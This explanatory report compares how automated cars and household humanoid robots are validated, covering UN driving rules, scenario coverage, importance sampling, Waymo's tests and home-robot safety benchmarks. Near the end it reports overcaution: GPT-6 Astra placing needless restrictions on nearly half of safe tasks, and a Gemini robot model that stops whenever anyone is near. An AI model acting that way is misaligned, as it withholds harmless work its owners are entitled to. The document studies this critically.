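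The global regulation took effect as a template on the day of the vote. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which reproduces the session reports, lists the United States, China and the EU among those in favour, and Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia as abstaining. The binding regulation, No. 185, is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* estimated that it would be in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. If no more than a fifth of the parties object, the regulation will enter into force around 30 January 2027, ten days after the Machinery Regulation starts to apply.

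Both sets of rules cover vehicles that do all the driving themselves within a stated operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the system will drive, such as road types, speed limits, weather and light. A carmaker seeking approval must first show that it runs a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and dealing with dangers, from early development until the cars are on the road. Independent auditors check this system. The maker then describes the operational design domain.

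Next, the maker has to show that the car drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human would. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's analysis of the draft, reports that makers have to show that their simulation tools are credible and that they understand the tools' limits. The authority judges whether each test environment is suitable and can ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests if it has doubts.

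The maker combines all this in a safety case arguing that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. After approval, the maker must monitor the cars in use, report serious events to the authorities and use what it learns to update its list of hazards. The vehicles carry recorders that store safety-related data, so investigators need not rely on the maker's account of a crash.

The rules contain almost no numbers. One requirement is that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but neither set of rules gives a limit on collisions per million kilometres. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group is still writing guidance on how to interpret the rules,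 including on simulation credibility and confirmatory tests. The international motoring federation welcomed the rules but called them the beginning of a regulatory framework, not a definitive validation of the technology (FIA, *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

### What happens to the same evidence under each set of rules

Suppose a company submits 3 million simulated hours without a serious injury. If it makes cars, the authority must examine the simulator, and the company must explain why the results are credible, submit track and road tests with them, and expect requests for more evidence. If it makes household humanoids and wants a certificate under ISO 13482, the assessor has almost no guidance on whether to count the simulated hours. One certification company might accept them and another might ignore them, so the robot maker could choose the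 one that accepts them.

The UN rules accept simulation as evidence and specify who examines it, but not how much weight it should carry. They don't state how many simulated kilometres are equivalent to a real one, and an authority could still be unconvinced by a car's good simulation results. A robot standard that copied these rules would give assessors a reason to question the simulator, but no criteria for deciding which answers to accept.

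In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, criticises the lack of fixed methods in the ISO revision. Lee argues that safety cannot be a property of the machine alone because robots and people change each other's behaviour. For example, a child might run towards a robot because it waved. In Lee's view, the standard acknowledges such dangers but has no binding criteria, test methods or enforcement for them. Lee also objects that older people, the main intended users of many care robots, are not systematically represented in the working groups.

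The magazine's introduction goes too far in saying that the update as a whole lacks limits, testing methods and enforcement. The 2024 draft has binding performance requirements for safety functions and example methods for evaluating braking distance and robots that board lifts. Enforcement is up to governments, since ISO cannot stop a sale. Lee's narrower point is much stronger, because a braking test will not show an assessor how the robot reacts to an excited four-year-old.

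There are still good reasons to leave methods open. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from the European association of automotive suppliers, praises rules for cars that favour no particular technology and focus on outcomes. Suppliers benefit from that flexibility, but the argument for it doesn't depend on their interest, because a test written for today's robots may make little sense for those sold in three years.

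Publishing a test also encourages makers to train for it. If a standard specified one kitchen's exact layout and a dummy that always crawled along the same path, a company could copy both in simulation and train its policy there until the robot passed every time. Passing would then be little evidence that the robot was safe in other kitchens. Lee's own account of the home supports this objection, because it treats clutter, visitors, pets and frail residents as normal conditions, and no fixed list of trials would cover them.

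The weakness of open methods is that someone competent must judge the maker's choices. Under the UN Regulation, carmakers are subject to an approval authority and auditors, and have a duty to report. Household robot makers have similar freedom to choose their tests, but in the United States nobody has to review those tests before sale, and in Europe an outside assessor may not have to either. The same difficulty arises in American car law. Sidley notes that federal vehicle standards must be specific and objective because manufacturers certify their own cars, and expects that the United States will almost certainly not adopt the UN text as law.

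Robot makers disagree about how much outside control they want. Agility Robotics has called for third parties to validate safety calculations, but it also wants the US government to favour voluntary, industry-led standards over binding regulation, according to Le Fil Robotique. Those positions are compatible if customers insist on validation. Warehouse operators can do that because they employ safety engineers and have workers to protect, but a family spending $20,000 on a robot has much less leverage.

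A compromise would let the maker choose the test situations but fix what it must prove about its methods. A standard could require paired trials for any simulated result used in a certificate, a record of the software version tested, and disclosure of every missed failure. ISO would not have to design a model kitchen. It is probably too late to add these requirements to the coming edition of ISO 13482, because members voting on a final draft can't change its technical content. The requirements would have to go into a later amendment, a new edition of the test methods, or the IEC's household standard while that is still in draft.

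## How car makers choose and count test scenarios

The UN rules let carmakers choose their own test situations, so a maker could choose easy ones. To guard against this, the industry derives the tests from the conditions in which the car will drive, so that an authority can retrace the choice. Much of the method comes from PEGASUS, a German research project on automated motorway driving. According to *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026), PEGASUS offered an alternative to driving impractically long test distances by dividing the vast range of traffic situations into manageable groups. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), which draws on the car industry for ways to describe farm work, lists the five steps of PEGASUS. Engineers process traffic data, set requirements, store the scenarios in a shared database, assess the system, and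 compare the evidence with the safety claims.

### Defining where the car may drive

Car makers start with the operational design domain (ODD) because it determines which skills the car needs. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), which is European Commission guidance on the EU's 2022 regulation for fully automated vehicles, gives an example. A car allowed to use junctions without traffic lights may have to turn without a signal to protect it, while a car restricted to motorways may not. The car also has to recognise when it is about to leave its ODD and respond.

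Changing the ODD changes which scenarios need testing. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how the American robotaxi company Waymo prepared to move from the suburbs of Phoenix to San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. The suburban ODD included roundabouts, tunnels and roads with speed limits up to 45 miles an hour. The new ODD had no roundabouts or tunnels and only included speed limits up to 30 miles an hour, but it added junctions with light-rail tracks. Waymo could therefore drop its roundabout scenarios but had to add some with trains.

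A list of road features leaves out some things that matter, such as how crowded the streets are. Waymo's recordings showed eight to nine times as many pedestrians in the new areas, and scenes with more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times as likely in San Francisco as in the suburbs. Its engineers added scenarios in which someone breaks out of a crowd into the road, a scooter rider suddenly leaves a crossing, and a person jumps from the back of a double-parked delivery truck.

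### Where the scenarios come from

Crash records show which collisions people have. But they come from police reports and later investigations, so they contain little about the seconds before impact, and some types of collision often go unreported. Driving logs help fill those gaps. In some studies, researchers put cameras and sensors in ordinary people's cars and record near-crashes as well as crashes. Waymo also uses recordings of the traffic around its own vehicles.

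Driving logs contain few dangerous events. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) calculated in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* that an average American driver has a police-reported crash once in 38 years. So experts add situations that nobody has recorded. Waymo's engineers combine types of road user, starting and finishing positions, traffic signals and manoeuvres, and remove combinations that can't cause a conflict, such as two oncoming cars that both turn right. They then add complications, such as low sun, a steep hill or a parked van that blocks the view.

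Ciuffo and colleagues recommend combining such descriptions without regard to how likely they are, so that engineers don't discard a case before estimating its frequency and severity. If a new log contains something the existing descriptions can't express, the engineers add a description and combine it with all the others.

### From words to exact values

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018) distinguished three levels of scenario. PEGASUS used these levels, and ISO 34502, the international standard for scenario-based safety evaluation of automated driving, later adopted them. *A Needle in a Haystack* (2021) defines the levels. A functional scenario describes events in words, for example "a car from the next lane cuts in ahead". A logical scenario expresses those events as parameters with ranges or probability distributions. A concrete scenario gives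 every parameter an exact value, so engineers can run and repeat it.

Suppose an automated car is driving at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when a slower car cuts in. The logical scenario could have three parameters:

- the other car's speed, from 10 to 29 m/s
- the gap between the cars as the other one crosses the lane marking, from 5 to 62 metres
- the other car's sideways speed, from 0.2 to 2.1 m/s

The sideways speed determines how much warning the automated car gets. Crossing a lane 3.5 metres wide takes seven seconds at 0.5 m/s and less than two at 2 m/s. Taking 20 evenly spaced values for each of the three parameters gives 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 concrete scenarios. If each takes ten seconds to simulate, one computer could run them all in about 22 hours.

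Adding the automated car's own speed, the other car's braking and the road's grip, again at 20 values each, would produce 64 million scenarios, which would take 20 years to run. Engineers call this parameter explosion. They have to leave some parameters out, and which ones they leave out affects the results.

de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, tested how much it matters. They took 362 real cut-ins from drone footage of German motorways and simulated each one as recorded, then again in several simplified forms. One form followed the UN's 2021 regulation on automated lane keeping, which assumes that the other car keeps a constant forward speed. That removes the braking of a driver who cuts in and then slows down. The choice of simplification significantly changed which runs failed, and some alternatives matched the recorded events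 better than the regulation's version did. An assessor should therefore ask for the same comparison before relying on a grid of 8,000 runs.

### Which crashes count as failures

ISO 34502 describes two kinds of safety target, a maximum rate of dangerous behaviour and a reference driver whose performance the car has to match in each scenario. For the maximum rate, the EU regulation gives as an example one death per ten million hours of operation, but lets the maker justify a different figure.

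The lane-keeping regulation requires the car to avoid collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) defines a foreseeable scenario as one whose likelihood in real traffic exceeds a threshold, and a preventable collision as one that a skilled, attentive driver could avoid.

One of the regulation's reference models, the "careful and competent" driver, reacts when a collision is less than two seconds away at current speeds. Braking starts 0.6 seconds later and takes another 0.6 seconds to build up to 7.59 m/s². If the other car in the example is travelling at 20 m/s, the gap initially closes at 10 m/s. It shrinks by 6 metres before braking starts, about 5.5 metres while the braking builds up, and about 4 metres at full braking until the speeds match. The total is roughly 15.5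 metres, ignoring the slight slowing when the driver lifts off the accelerator.

If the gap is 14 metres, the reference driver crashes too, so a crash by the automated car counts as unavoidable. If the gap is 17 metres, the reference driver avoids the collision, so a crash by the automated car counts as a failure. Engineers can run the reference driver through all 8,000 scenarios and sort them this way before they test the car.

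The boundary depends on the model. Another model in the same regulation assumes a reaction time of 0.35 seconds and braking at 6 m/s². It needs only about 12 metres to avoid a crash, so the crash at 14 metres would count as a failure. Real drivers also vary, so the 2023 paper gives each scenario a probability that a skilled driver would crash, while other methods give a yes or no.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, use the difficulty of each case to reduce the number of tests. They calculate how hard the automated car must brake to avoid a collision and compare that with how hard people brake. They exclude trivial and impossible cases and sample more densely where the risk is high. In *Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), they used 11,701 logged cut-ins to choose 36 test cases. They ran each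 case three times, and a single collision meant failure.

Autoware, an open-source driving system, passed all 36, but it failed 8 of the 14 skills tested and hit pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk in 79% of cases.

Liu and colleagues attach 95% confidence to a pass by assuming that a car that passes one case would very probably pass similar ones. The harder the case, the narrower the range of cases they treat as similar. This assumption is reasonable for a simple braking rule but less reliable for a learned driving program, which may behave differently after a small change in what its cameras see.

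### Ways of counting coverage

A total such as "10 billion simulated miles" can't measure coverage, because no total would equal 100%. The simplest measure of coverage is the share of a parameter grid that engineers have run. Running all 8,000 cut-ins would give 100%, but that leaves out values between the grid points, parameters nobody included, and all scenarios other than cut-ins.

Another measure counts combinations of factors. de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, sorted more than 200,000 logged scenarios from German motorways into ten categories, such as cutting in and overtaking. They also used 18 tags for details, such as a truck nearby or a vehicle alongside. This gives 180 combinations, and their measure is

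coverage = (1/180) × the sum over all combinations of min(N, n)/n

The score for each combination of a category and a tag is the number of logged examples divided by the number required, capped at 100%, so thousands of ordinary overtakings cannot make up for a shortage elsewhere. Coverage was 100% when ten examples of each combination were required, but lower when 100 were required. There were only 12 examples of a car changing lanes with another behind it while a nearby vehicle moved right, so that combination then scored 12%. The measure doesn't show whether any of the examples were dangerous, and it can miss a hazard that needs three things to coincide because it pairs a category with only one tag at a time.

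De Gelder and colleagues also found that their ten categories matched about 75% of the recorded driving time. In the rest, either no other vehicle was around or none was doing anything the categories covered. Adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead raised the figure to 100%. That addition was sensible, but a vague category such as "driving on a motorway" would also have raised it to 100% without describing anything useful.

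Full coverage is harder to reach when nearby vehicles are counted. For vehicles ahead in the same lane, coverage was complete only within 10 metres. It fell sharply when the count included vehicles in neighbouring lanes or behind, because few of the scenario categories involve them.

Neither measure can show what is missing from the logs. The drones filmed only cars and trucks at six motorway sites, so even a perfect score would not be evidence about pedestrians. De Gelder and colleagues treat the completeness of the logs as a separate question, and leave open how to measure it and how much coverage is enough.

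### Making rare crashes common

Scenario coverage alone doesn't give a crash rate. Engineers also need to know how often each situation occurs, and they need enough simulated crashes to estimate the rate. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by making dangerous events more common in the simulation and then correcting the estimate for the change.

Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens once in a million runs of ordinary traffic. Engineers change the simulated traffic so that it happens once in 100 runs. The event is now 10,000 times too common, so they give each run that contains it a weight of 1/10,000. In 100,000 runs, the cut-in occurs about 1,000 times. If the car crashes in 50 of them, the estimated crash rate is

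50 × (1/10,000) / 100,000 = 0.00000005

or one crash in 20 million ordinary runs. Without importance sampling, engineers would need about a billion runs to see 50 crashes. The general formula is

P(crash) ≈ (1/n) × Σ W(x) · C(x), where W(x) = p(x) / q(x)

Here n is the number of runs and x is the course of events in one run. C is 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it doesn't, p is the probability of x in real traffic, and q is its probability in the altered traffic.

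Zhao and colleagues tried this on a simulated car with automatic emergency braking modelled on a 2011 Volvo's. Estimating its crash rate in cut-ins took about 4,000 simulated miles, compared with 47 million miles of ordinary simulated driving. The two estimates agreed, which shows that the correction worked, but both used the same model of how people change lanes, so the agreement doesn't show that the simulated traffic was realistic.

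The estimated crash rate is correct only if p is correct. If the dangerous cut-in actually happens once in 100,000 runs, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate, and engineers could not detect the error from the results. They also need the right mix of gaps and speeds among the dangerous cut-ins, because a 5-metre gap leads to very different outcomes than a 15-metre gap.

The altered traffic must also include every situation that can cause a crash. If trucks never shed their loads in the simulation, the estimate leaves out the crashes this causes. Raising the frequency of the wrong events also makes the estimate unreliable. In the example, runs without the cut-in have a weight of about 1. A single crash in one of them would raise the estimate about 200-fold, and engineers would need many more runs to find out whether the crash was a fluke.

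Zhao and colleagues estimated p from lane changes recorded by 98 cars fitted with sensors. They found 403,581 lane changes, kept the 173,692 in which the gap was shrinking, and fitted smooth curves to the gaps and the times to collision. Most crashes come from the far end of such a curve, where there are few data and the fit is less reliable than it is for ordinary lane changes.

Liu and colleagues instead gave simulated drivers human errors, such as failing to notice a neighbouring car, and adjusted the error rates to match crash statistics. The simulated drivers then crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan. This close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the adjustment was meant to produce it. The team also had no real data to check the density and speed of its simulated traffic against.

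With this traffic, they estimated that Autoware would crash about once every 330 miles, 1,000 times as often as a human driver. Even a large error in p would not change the conclusion that Autoware is much less safe than a human driver. But for a car about as safe as a human, a twofold error could decide whether it passes.

### How Waymo does it

Waymo's collision-avoidance tests don't estimate a crash rate, so they avoid the problem of p. The company assembled more than 13,000 concrete scenarios for San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. In each one, the Waymo car has to respond to someone else doing something surprising. The potential conflict was with a pedestrian or cyclist in 48% of the scenarios and with another vehicle in the rest.

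Most of the scenarios are based on sensor data that Waymo recorded from staged encounters on a closed track. Engineers can then change the other road users' positions or speeds in simulation to make an encounter harder. They avoid adding many cases that are very easy or in which a crash is unavoidable, because the car and the reference driver would usually get the same result.

Waymo's reference is a simulated driver who is sober and always watching the danger. No real driver is that attentive all the time. When Waymo put this model in reconstructions of fatal crashes, as the driver responding to someone else's mistake, it reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo sets the model's reaction time, and uses a shorter one for pedestrians and cyclists.

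To pass, the car has to do at least as well as the reference in each of 35 groups of scenarios, in all vehicle conflicts combined, and in all pedestrian and cyclist conflicts combined. Scoring each group separately stops good results with turning cars from hiding bad results with children. Waymo counts both collisions and serious-injury events. A collision with a child on foot counts as serious if the estimated probability of an injury of level 3 or above is at least 1.5%. For adult pedestrians and cyclists, the threshold is 10%.

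The car met the criteria. Kusano and colleagues also describe a group of pedestrian scenarios in which its new software had more collisions than the previous version. The previous version braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and made no change. That judgement may well have been right, but an assessor who saw only the scores could have misunderstood them.

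The rule of three cannot be used to estimate an injury rate from 13,000 such tests, because they aren't a random sample of driving. The tests also exclude sensor failures and any later collision caused by the car's own emergency stop. Waymo relies on other methods for failures, including hazard analysis and simulations based on its recorded driving.

### The testers' own list

The main criticism of scenario testing is that testers measure coverage against a list they wrote themselves, so omitting a category doesn't lower their scores. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, found this weakness in methods that group similar scenarios automatically, because their coverage is limited by the features researchers chose beforehand.

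Waymo's results show that even a careful list of test scenarios can miss many hazards. Before launching in San Francisco and Phoenix, the company reviewed 419 events in which a test driver had taken over and a simulation then predicted a collision. The list had no equivalent for 106 of them, or 25%. Of these, 46 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways unexpectedly, an ordinary hazard in a city.

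Defenders reply that developers keep correcting the list with logs and crash data. Waymo added scenarios for the missing events, and Ciuffo and colleagues describe scenario collection as a "living process". This is a good answer, because test drivers take over whether or not a situation is on the list, so the logs can reveal missing scenarios. The 25% figure also overstates the gap in ordinary driving, since the review covered only difficult moments.

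Kusano and colleagues say that the process converges on a representative set of scenarios. The best evidence would be a share of missing events that falls from one review to the next, but they report only one review. Correcting the set also depends on a steady supply of events. Waymo had more than ten years of road testing, trained drivers who could take over before a crash, and national databases of other people's collisions. Even so, an event that happens once in 100 million miles will probably be missing from the set until a fleet has driven about that far, unless it appears in crash records or an expert thinks of it first.

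## Why household tasks resist scenario coverage

Waymo could fill the gaps in its scenario list because it had a known set of streets, national crash records and trained drivers who could take over. A maker of household humanoids that follows the same steps has difficulty with each one, starting with describing where the robot may work.

### A domain without an edge

Waymo could confirm from a map that its new area had no roundabouts. A robot maker can likewise limit its ODD to level indoor floors, but it can't list what will be lying on those floors, who will be in the room or what the owner will ask for. A car uses the same manoeuvres whatever destination its passenger gives it, but an owner can tell a humanoid to "put that away" and mean a teddy bear or an open bottle of drain cleaner.

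A narrower operational design domain (ODD) would make testing easier but disappoint buyers. Lee told IEEE Spectrum that a robot that is safe only in standardised rooms with healthy adults "is not really a domestic humanoid at all". Agility Robotics began with factories because it could make assumptions about the people and spaces there and then check them. The company expects a robot in a home to need far more evidence.

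An ODD also needs a plan for conditions outside it. A car that meets conditions it can't handle can usually slow down and pull over, but a humanoid may fall when it stops, and even if it stays upright it may still be holding something. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) describes simulated tests that interrupted robots while they were holding an object. The robots ran vision-language-action models, a common type of policy that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. A version trained to stop kept the object within 4.8 cm of where it was, on average, or 6.6 cm in longer runs, and caused no physical incidents.

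That is a good result for a gripper holding a tub of pudding. But if a humanoid is holding a pan of boiling water above a toddler, standing still, stepping back and putting the pan down could each be wrong, depending on where the child moves next. Stopping therefore needs its own set of scenarios, whereas a car can often resolve a dangerous scenario by stopping.

### Records that start at the injury

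The next step is to collect scenarios from crash records and driving logs. People are certainly injured at home. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) cites US National Safety Council figures of nearly a quarter of a million preventable deaths in 2023. Typically more than half happen at home, mostly from falls, poisoning, burns, choking and drowning. The team, mainly from Google DeepMind, built a safety test called ASIMOV-2.0 using records from a US surveillance system in which about 100 emergency departments report some 500,000 injuries a year, each with a short narrative.

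One hospital narrative describes a three-year-old who had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. It doesn't record who left the case within reach, or when, but leaving it there is the act to test in a robot that tidies bedrooms. A police crash report, by contrast, would normally record where the vehicles were and which one turned. To build a test scenario from the hospital narrative, an engineer or a language model has to make up what happened in the hours before the injury.

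The records also come from homes without humanoids, so they include no cases of a robot falling on someone. Jindal and colleagues argue against waiting for accident reports about robots, since these would be scarce and would come only after people had suffered great harm. Lee describes another source of data, saying that companies are reportedly paying contract workers around the world to film their chores in ordinary homes. The films show the variety of real kitchens, but people rather than robots do the work, and probably very few of the films include an injury.

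### When contact is the job

Car engineers then quantify each scenario and decide which outcomes count as failures. Time to collision works well for this because a car should touch nothing but the road. In a kitchen, it can't by itself distinguish failures from normal tasks, because it reaches zero whenever the robot picks up a cup.

Counting unwanted contacts is not enough to judge whether a household robot is safe. *RoboPRO* (2026), a simulated test of robot arms among obstacles, found collision rates of 9% to 15% with furniture and other objects even in uncluttered scenes. But a bump against a cupboard door may not matter, and a robot can hand a child a mug of scalding coffee without bumping anything.

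*SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single measure with ten rule templates in eight categories, written in a logic that can express the order of events. One rule requires the robot to keep a stable grip on an object until it releases it. Another requires the robot to sanitise after touching raw food before it touches anything clean. A monitoring program checks every moment of a simulated run against these rules.

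The hazard that looked worst to Huang and colleagues depended on how they measured violations. Collisions and bad contacts were the most frequent. When the team divided violations by the number of opportunities to commit them, collisions in the kitchen tasks were about as risky as letting go of an object that then rolled or fell. Cross-contamination lasted longest, because it continues until somebody cleans up. The team attributes much of that contamination to how the tasks were set up, which is fair, but an assessor who accepts one measure still accepts the ranking of hazards it produces. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, makes the related point that a safety claim covers only what the rule or cost function behind it captures.

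Some harm depends on what an object is and who can reach it. If a robot pours leftover bleach into an empty lemonade bottle, someone may later drink it, even though the movements are the same as for pouring water, the forces are small and nothing spills. Moving heart pills from a high shelf to the bedside table helps an 80-year-old who lives alone, but endangers a grandchild who comes to visit. The same concrete scenario, with every distance and speed unchanged, can therefore pass in one household and fail in another.

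Harm from a household task can come long after the robot has finished, as when a fire starts after it has left the kitchen or someone drinks something harmful from a lemonade bottle. A run in the BEHAVIOR Challenge, the largest current contest for simulated housework, ends after 1.5 times the average time a person needs for the chore, or about nine minutes, before anyone has drunk from the bottle. Testers can partly address this by scoring the state in which the robot leaves the room. *SafeStage* (2026) does this, so it can fail a robot that leaves a stack of dishes about to slide. It also checks for hazards before and during the task. Scoring the final state works only if somebody has already decided which states are dangerous, and whether pills left out are dangerous depends on who is visiting.

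Carmakers can settle doubtful cases with their formula for a careful and competent driver. No comparable formula exists for a careful housekeeper, who would notice the smell of the bleach and remember the grandchild.

### Emptying one dishwasher

The remaining step is to work out how much of the domain the tests cover. A single chore shows why this is difficult. The figures below are illustrative, not measured.

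Say that emptying a dishwasher consists of 50 sub-tasks, such as opening the door or lifting out a glass. That is close to the 61 actions Figure's robot took to unload and reload one. Suppose the household's crockery, cutlery and other items come from 300 kinds of object, and that each can be in 10 states, such as wet, hot, cracked or stuck inside another. Add 20 kitchen layouts and 10 arrangements of people and pets, from an empty room to a toddler holding on to the open door:

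50 × 300 × 10 × 20 × 10 = 30,000,000 cases

A company that has built a robot factory could afford to simulate all 30 million cases. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026), which describes an independent team's entry in the BEHAVIOR Challenge, reports that 1,000 simulated chores took about 20 hours on eight rented machines and cost about $300. At 30 cents a run, 30 million cases would cost $9 million, and 800 such machines would finish in about eight months. The true cost should be lower, because each of those runs was a whole chore lasting minutes, while a case here is a single step.

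The count leaves out order and timing. Ten items can come out of a dishwasher in 3,628,800 orders, and the order can matter, for instance if the robot sets wine glasses on the worktop and then swings a frying pan over them. Including every order raises the total to about 109 trillion cases, which would cost $33 trillion at the same price, even without varying when the toddler arrives.

Most of those cases are duplicates or impossible, and car engineers also face a rapidly growing number of cases when they add parameters. A standard remedy is to test every pair of values at least once. For the dishwasher, that takes at least 300 × 50 = 15,000 cases, and testing every combination of three values takes at least 300,000. But an accident may happen only when four things coincide, such as a bread knife standing point upward in a narrow galley kitchen with a child crouching beside the door.

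The more important difference is in the parameters. The gap between two cars is a number, so if an automated car copes with gaps of 14 and 16 metres, it will probably cope with 15, and engineers can concentrate their runs around the distance at which it starts to crash. Kinds of object don't lie on a scale like this, and success with a mug and a bread knife gives little reason to expect success with a baby bottle. Engineers can measure an object's weight and width, but a learned policy may also react to its colour, its shine or the picture printed on it. They therefore can't tell which untested objects fall between the tested ones and can be skipped.

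Even a full set of results would not give an injury rate, because nobody records how often a toddler stands behind an open dishwasher.

### What the home simulators contain

BEHAVIOR-1K is the largest collection of simulated housework. It has 1,000 activities in 50 scenes with more than 10,000 objects, according to *Openpi Comet* (2025), a report on an entry in the first BEHAVIOR Challenge. The challenge uses part of this collection. Its 2026 edition had 100 tasks in seven houses, up from 50 tasks in three, with 200 human demonstrations of each task (He, Ye and colleagues, *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, 2026).

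The 2025 winner completed 12.4% of its final test runs and the 2026 winner 48.2%, despite a tighter time limit. He et al. came second with 41.2%. In their own tests, their system completed 38% of the 50 older tasks, so the new tasks can't explain the improvement. The best simulated robots still don't finish about half the chores, and the simulated robot has a wheeled base, so it doesn't face a walking humanoid's balance problem.

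None of these scores measures harm. BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard* ranks by Q-score, the share of a task's goal conditions that the robot has met. The tasks listed in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) include hazardous ones such as cleaning up broken glass, spraying for bugs and disposing of batteries. A robot that scattered splinters while cleaning up broken glass would still get a full score if it met the goal conditions.

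Larchenko and colleagues also tried using GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, to control the robot. On 14 tasks where their trained policy was weak, it raised the average Q-score from 0.108 to 0.639. Long drives made the robot fall, so they capped its speed at 0.2 metres a second. The simulation also paused whenever the model was computing, and a typical run took about 17 times as long as the events in it. Pausing is legitimate in a contest about finishing chores, but it would also freeze a simulated toddler, whereas a real toddler would keep moving while the model computed.

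The other widely used family covers kitchens. *RoboCasa* (2024) began with 100 tasks, 120 kitchens and more than 2,500 objects. *RoboCasa365* (2026) has 365 tasks and 2,500 kitchens. Several groups have built safety tests on it because the original scores record only whether the task succeeded.

In those tests, finishing the chore was weak evidence of safety. *SafeStage* reports that 23.9% of all runs completed the task while breaking a safety requirement. Even when the instructions warned the robot about the specific hazard, 73% of successful runs contained a violation. Huang and colleagues tested seven policies and found that successful runs were generally safer than failed ones. A clear exception was plating and serving food, where successful runs broke a rule at about 10% of opportunities, compared with 6% across all runs. On the kitchen tasks, the more capable policies tended to be less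 safe, but with only five policies this trend could be chance.

Checking whether each run was safe is also difficult. *SafeCasa* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could classify recorded runs as safe or unsafe. Some of the unsafe runs would pass an ordinary task check because a dropped object happened to land in the right place. On 249 runs by a real robot policy in simulation, the best model classified 74.7% correctly, compared with the 66.7% it would have scored by calling every run safe. Thirty million runs would have to be checked automatically, and this model would pass many dangerous ones.

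### Whether the models recognise danger

Another group of tests leaves out most of the movement and checks whether the model that directs a robot can identify what could go wrong. These tests are relevant to the bleach and the pills, hazards that no contact sensor would detect.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) presented the first ASIMOV benchmark, which covered 500,000 situations. The best result agreed with the reference judgements 84.3% of the time. ASIMOV-2.0 is much smaller, with 319 written scenarios, 287 videos and 164 images, but its questions are harder. In September 2025, the three leading models named the most likely injury in a written scenario 92.3% of the time on average, but the best of them could tell whether a proposed action would make things better or worse only 74% of the time. GPT-5 scored 40 points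 lower on video than on text. When Jindal and colleagues asked models to point at objects that a robot with stated limits could safely handle, every model broke the limits in more than a third of cases.

*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's newer model is better at following safety instructions and noticing people. The model stops a humanoid when someone comes near and restarts it once the area is clear. That is sensible in a warehouse, but in a small flat somebody is nearly always near, so the robot would rarely get to unload the dishwasher. Google also announced another benchmark, which IT Brief UK calls ASIMOV-Agentic, for models that direct a robot through a whole task.

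*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most demanding of these tests. It has 1,632 tasks set in homes, workplaces and public places. In each, the model must decide whether to go ahead, refuse, ask a question, add precautions, recover from a mistake or call a person. An answer counts only if the choice, the reason and the proposed action are all correct. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, did this in 56.1% of tasks with a single image and 61.5% of those with a sequence.

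GPT-6 Astra erred mostly on the side of caution. It went ahead in fewer than 5% of the cases that needed some intervention, but put needless restrictions on 49% of safe single-image tasks and 42% of safe sequences. If a robot restricts nearly half of its owner's harmless requests, the owner has good reason to look for a way around its warnings. The model also proposed inadequate handling in 27.1% of the sequences where it had correctly recognised both the risk and the need for precautions.

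Models are even worse at judging a movement before it happens. *WAtcher* (2026) reports a test of whether ten general-purpose models could tell if the next second or so of planned robot motion would cause a hazardous event. The best reached 73% balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hazards caught and the share of safe movements let through. Guessing gives 50%. On questions about knives and hands, the models responded to the knife and took too little account of where the hand was. A specialised detector caught 94 of 100 hazards and raised 10 false alarms on 200 safe movements. At that rate, it would raise about three false alarms a minute during an ordinary chore, each signalling the robot to make a safe stop.

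*ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) scores doing nothing as the correct response to a dangerous scene. Well-known robot policies commanded movement in 96% to 100% of the scenes, and safety training cut one policy's rate from 98.9% to 9.7%. This scoring is flawed for homes, because a robot fails if it pulls its arm away from a child's hand and passes if it freezes beside a fire.

Very little of this testing addresses the five groups of harm that a safety claim for a household humanoid has to cover: falling on someone, striking or crushing someone, dropping or misusing dangerous things, causing a fire or flood, and failing to help.

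| Test | What it scores | Groups of harm it touches |
|---|---|---|
| BEHAVIOR Challenge (BEHAVIOR) | Share of goal conditions met | None |
| SafeCasa (Kim and colleagues) | Drops and collisions, mainly with objects | Two: striking, dropping |
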